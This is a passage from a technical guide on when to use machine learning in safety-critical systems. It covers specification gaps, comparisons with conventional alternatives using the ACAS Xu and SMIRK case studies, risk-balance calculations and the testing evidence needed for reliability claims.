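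Recognising a pedestrian fails the test earlier, because people cannot fully define what the system should recognise. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" would better reflect the intent. Someone still has to define a person in camera pixels. Salay and Czarnecki try a rule that counts any standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head as a pedestrian. It misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and anyone whose head is behind another object. It also depends on terms such as "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels. Another of their rules, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, excludes some objects but cannot confirm that the rest are people.

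To run the test, one engineer can write the rules while another looks for cases the rules get wrong. If each fix leads to new exceptions, the function probably has only a partial specification. The engineers should apply the test in the function's operating context, because "person" may be impossible to define on a city street but easy to define in a hall where everyone must wear an electronic tag. The tag rule depends on how well entry to the hall is controlled, since a visitor without a tag would not count as a person.

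### The gap between intended and specified behaviour

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They give three causes:

- The environment is complex and keeps changing.
- The system itself is complex and hard to predict.
- The machine takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement.

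A team can easily overlook the last cause when it copies a task description written for people. As McDermid and colleagues point out, a person asked to drive from York to London fills in the missing details along the way. If a machine drives, the developers have to settle those details or leave them to the machine.

Conventional logic can have the same gap. Spanfelner and colleagues start with the safety goal of preventing unintended activation of an emergency brake. To make the goal testable, a designer might require that the brake stay off when the system detects no obstacle. This requirement assumes braking is unintended only when nothing is there, so the brake could still activate for a drifting plastic bag. Spanfelner and colleagues also cite a court case about an airbag whose designers had represented an accident as a certain acceleration. Other events can produce the same acceleration,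 and the system could not distinguish them from a crash.

Training a model on examples does not close the gap. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect, because instead of writing a full specification, the developers have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intent. In their example, a model gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign.

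### Why a missing specification does not settle the choice

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that functions for recognising categories such as "pedestrian" may require machine learning, because people can define these categories only partly by rules and also need examples. This is plausible if the system has to recognise pedestrians, but a system that only has to avoid injuring them may not need to recognise them.

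The team can first try to do without the function. A fence or a separate route for carts could remove the need to distinguish people from machines. The team can also narrow the operating context, as developers do when they restrict automated vehicles to mapped areas or certain stretches of motorway. Burton and colleagues note that such restrictions reduce what the system can do, so the team should check whether the reduced function still meets the need.

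A simpler proxy function may also meet the need. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". Engineers can specify the second function precisely and build it from distance sensors and programmed signal processing. Detecting all obstacles includes detecting all pedestrians, so the proxy is good enough for a vehicle that only has to avoid them, but not if the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person.

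In the robot hall, an obstacle detector would meet the safety requirement but not the productivity one, just like the light barrier. As the airbag case shows, tests of a proxy should count both the dangerous cases it misses and the harmless cases it includes.

Salay and Czarnecki used this reasoning to propose an addition to ISO 26262. Before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers would have to assess whether a programmed component could acceptably implement it. If so, they would have to use programming. Where one component has several requirements, they suggest using a programmed part for those that can be fully specified and a trained part for the rest. Their rule would fill much of the gap in the existing standards, although "acceptably" still needs a definition. For example, an engineer may be able to specify a physical simulation completely but find that it runs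 too slowly for a control system. A trained approximation might then be worth considering, even though the function can be fully specified.

The missing specification also counts against AI because it rules out some of the usual checks. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many by reviewing the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. The table shows the share that remained usable.

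| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network for recognising pedestrians usually lacks a full specification and is hard for people to interpret, so it meets neither condition for easy checking. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but presumably no more than about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. These figures are only a rough guide to the loss because they count methods rather than the faults each method finds.

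The fact that nobody can fully specify the function is therefore a reason to consider AI, but also a warning about the evidence it will need. In the justification, the team should also explain why it cannot avoid the function, which proxies it tried and where they fell short.

### Research on requirements for learned components

If AI passes these checks, the team still has to write requirements for the trained component. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the available methods and concludes that full specification is impractical and partial specification is the viable approach. It also finds that two assurance methods Hawkins helped to develop, SACE for autonomous systems and AMLAS for machine learning components, give no detailed guidance on writing clear requirements for a trained component.

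Salay and Czarnecki proposed writing the strongest partial specification possible, together with requirements for the training and test data. Such a specification could include the height limit for pedestrians and a rule that moving a person to another part of the image must not change the classification. Developers can use these rules to choose a model, train it, test it and check its output in service.

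The data requirements need attention because examples can be as ambiguous as rules. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. People may label pedestrians more consistently than web pages, but a team can easily check by repeating the experiment on its own images before it relies on the labels.

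*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a US highway. Its requirement template covers the context, the condition, the quantity measured, the acceptable value, the number of inputs, the failure probability and the confidence. Most of these parts would also suit a requirement for conventional logic. The number of inputs is especially useful for a camera system, because a long run of bad frames may be harmful even when a single one is not.

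The top requirement is that the car stay within a safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive that the error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then derive targets for the model that detects lane markings. It must find more than 91% of the markings (recall), and more than 99.5% of its detections must be correct (precision).

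The accuracy target is the weakest part of the argument. A calculation that allows for errors persisting from frame to frame gives a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues settle on 0.889 after considering other safeguards and validation results. This roughly quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%, while the recall and precision targets still use the 2.7% limit. They leave the full derivations to later work. In a real project, a reviewer should ask how much each safeguard contributes, and whether the relaxed target was based on the hazard or on what the model could achieve. The case study also begins with machine learning already chosen, so it cannot show that the lane function needs machine learning.

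Requirements for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out actions on their own, also raise the question of when the program should stop and hand over to a person. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) propose in *Regret Dominates Surprise* that engineers settle this before deployment. Engineers hold workshops to find situations in which an agent could complete its task but make a worse choice than an available alternative. They then set thresholds on a score that determines whether the agent carries on, reconsiders or calls a person.

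In their example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medication. The score rises as the resident ignores prompts, responds slowly or refuses, and as the resident's estimated trust falls. It reaches 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, just below the default threshold of 0.6 for reconsidering. The severity of the possible harm affects the result only through settings the engineers choose. The score could stay low when a resident promptly accepts the wrong medicine, so it would be a poor substitute for a hazard analysis.

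The evidence is also preliminary. In 100 simulated runs, the method cut undetected failures to almost zero, compared with 96% for a system that relied only on sensors. Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the thresholds retrospectively to the recorded behaviour of seven language models in 208 scenarios with harmful tasks. Refusals improved meaningfully for only two models, both of which had already refused more than 80% of the tasks. A requirements team can fix handover conditions in advance, but should derive them from its own hazards, not from this score.

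## Comparing AI with conventional alternatives

When the requirements don't name a technology, the team can compare options that work in very different ways. It lists the options, starting with those that need the least technology, and rejects any that don't meet a mandatory requirement. It then compares the rest on performance, failure behaviour, verifiability, maintenance and cost.

### Listing the options

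The list extends the machinery designers' order of preference, in which removing a hazard comes before guarding against it. For the robot hall it might look like this:

| Option | Example in the robot hall | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Fit a motor too weak to injure anyone | Can the arm still lift its load? |
| Restrict the operation | Send carts through only during breaks, when the arm is off | Does production allow it, and will staff keep to the timetable? |
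| Use a simple device | Put up a fence or light barrier | How often will carts stop the arm? |
| Use programmed logic or a physical model | Ignore a broken beam if a cart reports that it is there | Can a worker walk in beside a cart? |
| Combine conventional logic with AI | Slow the arm whenever the beam breaks, and stop it if a trained detector sees a person | Would slowing the arm be enough without the detector? |
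| Use AI alone | Let a trained detector decide when the arm stops | Does anything protect a person the detector misses? |

The team starts with the first option in the order but may end up choosing any of them. If an early option fails quickly, the team should still record why, because a reviewer will probably ask.

Examining the combined option often shows that a simpler one is enough. If the arm's slow speed keeps the contact force below the 150-newton limit, the team does not need the detector. A light barrier that slows the arm instead of stopping it would then protect the workers, and the carts would no longer cause stops. The team should therefore test each guard on its own before adding AI.

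If the combined option still needs AI, the team has to decide what the AI may change. If a detector can only add a stop, the arm keeps moving slowly when the detector misses a person, but if it can cancel a stop, the same miss leaves the arm at full speed. The risks of the two designs can therefore be very different even when their models and error rates are identical. Bloomfield and colleagues outline a safety monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the hall, such guards might slow the arm when the lighting leaves the tested range, when the camera image freezes, or when the arm exceeds a speed limit.

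### Rejecting some options and comparing the rest

The team should decide which requirements are mandatory before it sees any results. The limit on contact force is clearly mandatory, but it is less clear whether the limit of 5 minutes of stops per shift is. If it is, the plain light barrier is ruled out, because it causes 20 minutes of stops. If the limit is only a target, the barrier remains an option, and the team has to decide how much another 15 minutes of production per shift is worth.

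An option also fails a mandatory safety requirement if nobody can supply evidence that it meets the requirement. For this reason, the panel saw's hand detector did not qualify as a protective device, although it might have worked well.

The team then compares the remaining options on five criteria:

- **Performance:** how well the option meets the requirements across the whole operating context, including how often it acts when it shouldn't.
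- **Failure behaviour:** what happens when the option fails, and whether anyone notices. As Adler and Klaes point out, a protective function can fail by not acting, but a shutdown at the wrong moment can also be dangerous. A light barrier can stop the arm when its own power fails, whereas a detector that misses a person usually gives no sign of it.
- **Verifiability:** what evidence the team can obtain. It may be able to check every combination of inputs to a small program, but only a sample of the images a detector might receive.
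- **Upkeep:** what the option needs to keep working. Electronic tags need batteries and replacements, while a trained model may need new data and fresh tests when the carts or work clothes change.
- **Cost:** the cost over the option's whole life, including data collection, labelling, assessment and lost production.

A single weighted score is a poor way to combine these results, because a low purchase price could offset a dangerous failure. It is better to show the results side by side and explain which difference decided the choice.

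### Keeping the comparison fair

The team needs to evaluate all the options in the same operating context and on the same test cases. This is harder when the options use different sensors, because a recording with only camera images cannot test a radar. The team then has to record every sensor during the same approaches. Nobody should use the test cases to train the model or adjust the programmed rules.

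Each option should receive comparable effort. If specialists spend six months improving a neural network and an engineer spends an afternoon on the conventional version, the results will mostly reflect the difference in effort. The people who tune the conventional option should want it to succeed, and the team should record the time, expertise and number of redesigns that went into each option.

The team should report rare and dangerous cases separately from the average. Suppose a detector finds 999 of 1,000 upright workers but only 12 of 20 who are crouching. Its overall detection rate is 99.1%, but it misses 40% of the crouching workers, who may be the least able to get out of the way.

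The comparison also has to separate the AI's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. Suppose stops fall from 20 minutes to 3 per shift after a team installs an AI detector, but the team also repainted the floor so that carts pass further from the beam. The team can test the new layout with the old barrier. If stops then total 8 minutes per shift, the layout saved 12 minutes and the detector only 5.

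The team should date the comparison and record the version of each product and model. Sensors get cheaper, and both conventional methods and trained models improve, so a sound choice can become outdated before the design is finished. The team should also list the events that would reopen the comparison, such as a new device that meets the requirement, a change in the operating context, a retrained model, or a type of failure in service that the tests did not cover.

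### ACAS Xu: a network in place of a table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) helps an unmanned aircraft avoid other aircraft by turning. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It selects the advisory using a table of scores that engineers computed with dynamic programming, an optimisation method. The inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, their speeds, two angles, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

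*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a collision avoidance table that covers 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing certified avionics. Modern hardware could hold it, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that a version under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

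The table gives a correct answer for every situation on its grid, so this function passes the specifiability test. The reason for considering AI was the memory the table required, and the network was trained to approximate logic that engineers had already specified.

Julian and colleagues considered several alternatives to a neural network. Earlier compression methods that removed repetition from the table could not shrink it enough without harming performance. Linear regression was far too inaccurate. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in only 2%. The network was about a thousand times smaller than the table and about fifty times smaller than the 120-megabyte limit. Being so far below the limit did not help to meet the stated need, so any more accurate method that fitted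 within it would have been a strong alternative.

Julian and colleagues put more effort into the neural network than into the decision trees. They varied the depth of the trees. For the network, they designed a penalty for wrong advisories during training and tried different training methods and numbers of layers. Because the network ran 50 times slower than the table, they split it into 45 small ones, which solved the speed problem. But in a simulation of 10 million encounters, the small networks caused 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. After two more changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The final networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table but gave fewer alerts overall. The trees might also have improved with as many redesigns,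 though perhaps not enough to match the networks.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later examined the networks in a way that random simulation could not. They worked backwards from collisions to see whether the aircraft could have reached them from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

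Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions when the two aircraft stayed at the same height. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none. They could prove safety only under restricted conditions, for example when the aircraft flew between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original version.

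These results do not show that compression caused the failures, because Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, not the original table. In one failure, a fast intruder entered the system's range and hit a slow aircraft even though the system commanded a turn at once. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, so the table might have failed too. Another failure looks more specific to the networks. The advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, two values for the same direction.

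*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) presents a conventional alternative to the neural networks. It turns each of the system's five tables into a graph of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same answers, which saves space without changing any advisory. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. Boniol and colleagues checked the resulting program against every table entry. On one small embedded computer, the program took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for the networks.

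They also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where the tables called for a turn. The average therefore hid the networks' worst results, which were in the situations the system exists to handle. However, these tables cover about 450 million situations, compared with 120 million in the 2018 table, so part of the disagreement may come from a change of version. Julian and colleagues had measured 90% to 94% agreement on turns between their large network and their own table.

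| Representation | Size | Agreement with the table | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in 2018 | More than 2 GB | Exact | Too large for existing certified avionics |
| Decision trees, Julian and colleagues | Up to 100 MB | Less than 94% | Many changed advisories |
| Large network, Julian and colleagues | 2.4 MB | 98% | 50 times slower than the table |
| Decision diagrams, Boniol and colleagues | 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each of five tables | Exact | One intruder at a time |

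The published decision diagrams store only the best advisory, but the system needs the scores of all five advisories to choose a turn when several aircraft are nearby. Julian and colleagues wanted the system to handle up to 30 aircraft. A team with that requirement would have to reject the diagrams, even though they are small and exact, and should reopen its comparison if someone finds a compact way to store the scores as well. If a system needs to avoid only one aircraft at a time, the diagrams are now a conventional option that meets the memory limit.

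Engineers can also keep parts of the table as a backup for when the networks are unreliable. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this combination needs at least 65 megabytes per table, or 325 for all five. The total exceeds the 120 megabytes that would have been sufficient in 2018, so the backup could cancel the advantage that justified the networks.

The baseline also has faults. Boniol and colleagues tested the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the system and proved for some of the networks. Four of the ten failed for at least one table. Matching a table exactly therefore does not guarantee safe behaviour, and a fair comparison has to measure both options against the need.

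In 2018, the ACAS Xu table was too large for the available memory. The conventional methods that Julian and colleagues considered did not shrink it enough, but a neural network did. This established a need for a smaller representation, but not that only AI could provide one or that the networks were safe.

### SMIRK: what a trained model adds to radar

SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake for which Borg and colleagues published a safety case, combines conventional logic with AI. A radar tracks objects ahead, and a program calculates the time to collision. If that time is less than 4 seconds, a trained model examines the camera image for a pedestrian. A second trained model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and programmed rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the first model detects a pedestrian and both checks pass.

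The trained models receive an image only after the radar has reported an object, so they cannot find a pedestrian whom the radar has missed. They can only prevent the car from braking. The AI is therefore useful for avoiding what Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, when the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. However, the models may also reject a real pedestrian. The requirements allow the pedestrian detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

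Accepting more missed pedestrians in exchange for less ghost braking, where the car brakes for something that isn't there, can be sensible. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judged that a missed pedestrian could easily be fatal but that the driver could still brake. Ghost braking could also be fatal, they judged, and the driver would have almost no chance to counteract it.

The test plan does not compare the full system with radar alone, so it cannot show how much the AI helps. Running the plan's 38 basic scenarios with the trained models switched off would measure this. The car would hit a pedestrian in 25 of them and another object in 13 unless it braked. If the radar worked perfectly, a system that braked for every object would be right in the 25 pedestrian scenarios and wrong in the other 13. The trained models could improve on that result only in the 13, and they could wrongly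 fail to brake in the 25. Testing a third version, with programmed rules about the size or movement of the object, would show whether such rules are enough or the system needs a trained model.

The operating context further weakens the case for AI. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose ideal conditions, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, and no objects except at most one pedestrian. If these conditions always hold, anything the radar detects on a collision course must be a pedestrian, so there is nothing to classify. Classification matters only because Borg and colleagues accept that other objects may still appear. They represent these objects with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders rather than animals or rubbish bins, and they name the limited validity of such artificial counterexamples as one of their main lessons. The evidence is therefore weakest for distinguishing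 pedestrians from other objects, which is the task that could justify using AI.

On a real road, with signs, animals and cars close behind, a system that brakes for everything could well be unacceptable, which makes the need to recognise pedestrians more plausible. SMIRK can't establish this because it runs only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against using it in a real vehicle. They set out to demonstrate a complete safety case for a trained component, not to justify choosing one, so a team that reuses their argument will still have to compare the trained component with conventional alternatives.

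### How strongly to prefer conventional logic

When a conventional option and an AI option both meet the requirements, engineers can reasonably disagree about which to favor.

Adler and Klaes would favour the conventional option. They propose that a safety argument first show that the developers have avoided data-driven models as far as reasonably practicable, by arguing that any model used "can hardly be replaced with traditional safety-critical software". The developers must then limit the consequences of the model's failures, for instance with plausibility checks, before they argue that the failures are rare enough. The proposal makes sense because the established measures against software faults do not suit trained models, and because an unnecessary model introduces avoidable failures.

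The word "replaced" is ambiguous. If it means that the conventional program must do the job equally well, the proposal requires little more than a fair comparison, but if a conventional program only has to exist, the rule could lead a team to choose the more dangerous option. Adler and Klaes see a similar danger in the current standards, which they say may keep autonomous systems with AI safety functions off the European market "even though they would increase safety".

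Engineers can take a neutral view, treating AI as one option among several and judging each by the risk that remains. The main argument for this is that conventional logic can also fail badly. The airbag that could not tell a crash from another sudden acceleration was programmed, as were the ACAS Xu tables that violated four expected properties. Under this view, engineers are justified in preferring conventional logic only to the extent that the evidence for it is better. The weakness of this view is that engineers may know far more about how one option fails than another, even when both have the same test score.

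One can also argue that a project must sometimes adopt AI. The ALARP duty concerns risk and makes no exception for unfamiliar technology. If an AI function would prevent serious injuries at a modest cost, an employer who rejects it would have to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This argument follows from the general duty but depends on a credible estimate of the benefit.

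Much of the disagreement is about how a team should weigh its uncertainty about the AI function's failure rate. Suppose a conventional device misses one person in 1,000, and long experience supports that figure. A trained detector misses one in 2,000 in tests, but the team cannot rule out one in 200 in conditions that the tests did not cover. On the best estimates, the detector misses half as many people as the device, and under the ALARP argument the team might even have to use it. But if the rate could be one in 200, the detector might miss five times as many, and Adler and Klaes's caution seems justified.

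ACAS Xu is a reason to take the pessimistic figure seriously. Its final networks did as well on average as the lookup table in 10 million simulated encounters, while a targeted search of an early prototype found collisions within a minute. Yet a team that always assumes the worst would never adopt anything new, including new conventional devices. A guard can make the choice easier if it ensures that the detector and guard together miss no more than one person in 1,500, because the combination then beats the conventional device even on the pessimistic figure.

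A reasonable rule is to choose the conventional option if it meets the requirements and leaves no more risk than the AI function. The team should choose the AI function on safety grounds only if it is still safer under a pessimistic but credible estimate of its failures. If it is safer only under the best estimate, the team can add a guard, narrow the operating context or collect more evidence. The team should agree how pessimistic to be before seeing the test results, because afterwards everyone will know which level of pessimism favours which option.

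## Weighing the safety benefit against the added risk

An AI function can prevent some accidents and cause others. A team that justifies the function on safety grounds has to estimate both, then work out how much of the estimate it can prove before anyone builds the system.

### The risk balance

The calculation itself is simple:

> new accident rate = baseline rate − accidents prevented + accidents of new kinds

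Suppose a port wants to fit its cranes with a camera and a trained model that stops the load when someone walks underneath. The crane driver now watches for people. Using invented numbers, say the port has 10 accidents per million lifts, and the model would prevent 4 of them but cause 1.5 of a kind the port has never had. The new rate would be 10 − 4 + 1.5 = 7.5 per million lifts. If the model still prevented 4 accidents but caused 5 new ones, the rate would rise to 11 and the safety argument would fail.

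The team takes the baseline rate from accident records, then reviews those accidents to estimate how many the model could have prevented. Perhaps 5 of the 10 involved a person under a moving load, and the model would have stopped the crane in time in 4 of those. It could not have prevented the others, such as those caused by snapped cables.

New kinds of accidents are harder to estimate because there are no records of them, so the team has to work out how the model could hurt someone. A crane that stops suddenly makes its load swing, so a false alarm could injure a person standing nearby. If the model causes 300 needless stops per million lifts, and one in 200 injures someone, there would be 1.5 accidents per million lifts. With 1,000 needless stops, there would be 5. Drivers may also watch less carefully once they expect the model to catch their mistakes.

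A lower total accident rate may be worse if the prevented accidents are bruises and the new ones are deaths, so the team should do the calculation separately for each level of severity. The model may also shift risk from people who walk under loads to people who stand beside them. And if faster work lets the port increase from 1 million to 1.5 million lifts a year, a rate of 7.5 accidents per million lifts means about 11 accidents a year, one more than before.

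The safety consultancy Adelard doubts that an operator could show risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) with an AI system that brings only marginal benefits on some of its inputs, particularly if the system also introduces significant new hazards. Adelard gives this view in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research report RRR-133 for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

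### How much testing the claim needs

In the crane example, the AI function reduces accidents only if it causes fewer than 4 new ones per million lifts. The direct way to test this is to operate the cranes and count. The 3/*n* rule for accident-free hours also works for lifts, and its derivation is short. If every lift has the same chance *p* of a new accident, and the lifts are independent, the chance of *n* lifts without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

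> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. To show that *p* is below 4 per million, the port therefore needs about 750,000 lifts without a new accident. One crane making 250 lifts a day would take more than eight years to make that many.

Even if the true rate is the hoped-for 1.5 per million lifts, about two out of three such trials would include at least one new accident and so fail to prove the claim. A trial of 3 million lifts could allow for up to six new accidents and would succeed about five times in six, but the port should expect it to cause four or five.

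The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Thousands of video frames of the same person crossing the quay are closer to one trial than to thousands. Lifts on dry summer days are weak evidence for rainy nights. How often each condition occurs in the trials matters as well as which conditions are included, because a trained model tends to do best on the conditions most common in its training data. Adelard adds that developers often split one dataset into training and test parts. A good result on the test part shows that the model fits the data, but this testing cannot reveal a fault that both parts share.

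Engineers usually need far fewer tests for conventional software because they can test the values at which the program should change its behaviour and infer what happens in between. Adelard warns that this inference may not hold for trained models, which sometimes fail far from any expected boundary. Retraining is also expensive because it can change the model's behaviour on any input, so the developers will probably have to validate the whole model again. If the port installs an update, it could therefore lose the evidence from its 750,000 lifts.

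### What the team can show before the system exists

At the requirements stage, the team usually has no finished model to test, so it has to break the claim into quantities it can measure sooner. The port could run a prototype, or a similar product, with its output disconnected from the crane. The device would record when it would have stopped a lift, and someone would check whether each stop would have been necessary.

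Suppose the prototype makes 6 needless stops in 20,000 lifts, which is about 80 days of work for one crane. The 95% upper limit is then about 590 needless stops per million lifts. If one needless stop in 200 injures someone, the stops would cause at most about 3 new accidents per million lifts, which is below the limit of 4. This trial is nearly forty times smaller than the direct one, and the prototype can't hurt anyone during it.

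This shortcut depends on the figure of one in 200, which needs its own evidence, such as measurements of how far loads swing and records of where people stand. It also covers only the accidents the team has thought of, and the team cannot learn from a disconnected device how drivers behave once they rely on it. The team has to turn any questions this leaves open into conditions for later stages.

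| Part of the balance | Evidence at the requirements stage | Condition for later |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | Accident and near-miss records, checked for gaps | Keep recording in the same way after installation |
| Accidents prevented | A review of past accidents and the time available to stop | Test the final model with dummies moving under loads |
| Accidents from needless stops | A disconnected prototype and measurements of swing | Repeat the count with the final model before connecting it |
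| Accidents from unforeseen causes | A hazard analysis and physical limits on the crane | Start with few cranes and extra protection |

Each condition should have an owner, a threshold and a consequence. For example, the port might leave the model disconnected if the model causes more than 400 needless stops per million lifts. If a condition has no consequence, the team has only postponed the question, and the port will already have paid for the cameras when the team returns to it.

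The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts that a new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty. It suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until the operator understands the risks better. But it expects the risk to be tolerable and ALARP during this period too, so an operator can't justify an intolerable risk at the start by promising better data later.

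### Two acceptance criteria

A favourable balance doesn't settle how much effort the developers should put into reducing the remaining failures, or when the function is safe enough to use. A safety case can deal with these questions by making two separate claims:

- The developers have reduced failures of the AI function as far as reasonably practicable.
- The probability of a dangerous failure is below a fixed target, at a stated level of confidence.

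Meeting the safety target and reducing failures as far as is practicable are separate requirements, and a model can satisfy either one without the other. Suppose the crane's safety analysis allows the model to miss one person in 100, but the best model anyone can reasonably build misses one in 20. The port shouldn't use that model, even though the developers have done all they can. A model that misses one person in 200 meets the target, but if a cheap second camera would halve that rate, the developers still have more to do.

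A demanding target is for the system to add almost nothing to people's everyday risk of death. The team can also require the function to be at least as safe as comparable equipment, though none exists for many AI functions. Or it can require the function to cause fewer accidents than people doing the same job. This last target is often the easiest to meet, which gives developers a reason to prefer it, so the team should choose the target before testing.

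The two claims also need different evidence. Records of how the developers chose the model, improved the data and investigated errors support the claim about practicability. The claim about the target needs a final test on data that nobody used in that work. If the developers use the test failures to improve the model, they need new test data, because they have partly fitted the model to the old test.

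Developers can sensibly stop improving a model when further work brings little benefit for its cost, but this is weak evidence that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Progress may have stalled because a camera is in the wrong place, for example, and moving it might help more than another month of training. Developers should therefore also consider changes outside the model before they claim ALARP.

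### Error rates and integrity targets

The 3/*n* rule shows how much more testing a stricter target requires. The table applies it to the least demanding end of each safety integrity level (SIL).

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands (SIL 1) | About 30 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | About 300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | About 3,000 |
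| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | About 30,000 |

The weld inspection model in ONR's sandbox has a target close to the one in the first row. To show a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence, it would have to find 29 out of 29 representative defects. Even passing 30,000 trials would not qualify a trained model for SIL 4, because a good test score does not establish a SIL.

In 2022, Adler and Klaes found that even the lowest of the usual error rates was too high for SIL 4. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved and error rates vary widely between tasks. The recent evidence concerns what developers can demonstrate, and the outlook for that has improved much less.

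In 2026, Adelard judged it "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software. It considers the difficulty of defining correct behaviour and the limits of testing effectively insurmountable with current technology for all but the simplest applications. This is an expert judgement rather than a new measurement, because Adelard does not report error rates. The SIL 1 certificate that Invanta announced for its camera sensor is compatible with this judgement, since stopping a machine when a person enters a zone is a fairly simple function.

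*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reports that aviation also has no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rate of a machine learning component and no agreed way to show that developers built it with enough rigour. Many models give a confidence value with each output, but Adelard found little evidence that these values match the chance that the output is correct and advises against using them in reliability calculations.

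### Claiming less for the AI function

If a team cannot show that an AI function is reliable enough, it can design the system so that less depends on it. Adelard describes three claims that an operator can make about a failure of the AI:

- The system can tolerate the failure because no output of the AI would create a hazard.
- The failure could create a hazard, but another part of the system or a person would prevent it.
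- The failure could cause harm, but the AI prevents or reduces more serious risks.

The last claim requires weighing the safety benefit against the added risk, and it also needs the most evidence about the AI. A team will probably use different claims for different hazards. The port might tolerate errors in a model that suggests when to service the cranes, prevent the worst effects of a sudden stop, and accept the few remaining injuries because the model saves more people than it hurts.

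A guard can make the balance much less sensitive to the model's errors. Suppose the port adds a conventional limiter that lets the model stop the crane only gently. Only one needless stop in 1,000 then injures someone, so 300 needless stops cause 0.3 accidents. Because a gentle stop takes longer, the model prevents only 3 accidents instead of 4. The new rate is 10 − 3 + 0.3 = 7.3, slightly better than the 7.5 without the limiter. But if the model makes 1,000 needless stops, the rate is 8 with the limiter and 11 without it.

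The same approach reduces what developers have to prove about the AI. The table compares the most common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI function must do | What the rest of the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Meet the whole safety target | Nothing |
| Advice only | Avoid misleading the person too often | The person must notice bad advice in time |
| Guard | Keep dangerous commands fairly rare | Block nearly all dangerous commands |
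| Second independent channel | Catch much of what the other channel misses | Keep working when the AI fails |

Suppose the target is one accident per million operations, and an AI function gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 operations. A guard that misses one dangerous command in 1,000 would meet the target. The developers could then support their claim about the AI with about 3,000 failure-free trials instead of 3 million.

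This multiplication works only if the guard and the AI fail independently. If one in ten of the AI's dangerous commands occurs in thick fog, and the fog also blinds the guard, the accident rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the target. The team should therefore measure how often the guard fails in situations where the AI fails, not on average. Two AI channels are particularly likely to share failures. Adelard notes that developers can train each model differently, but that incomplete requirements or incorrect data would still affect both.

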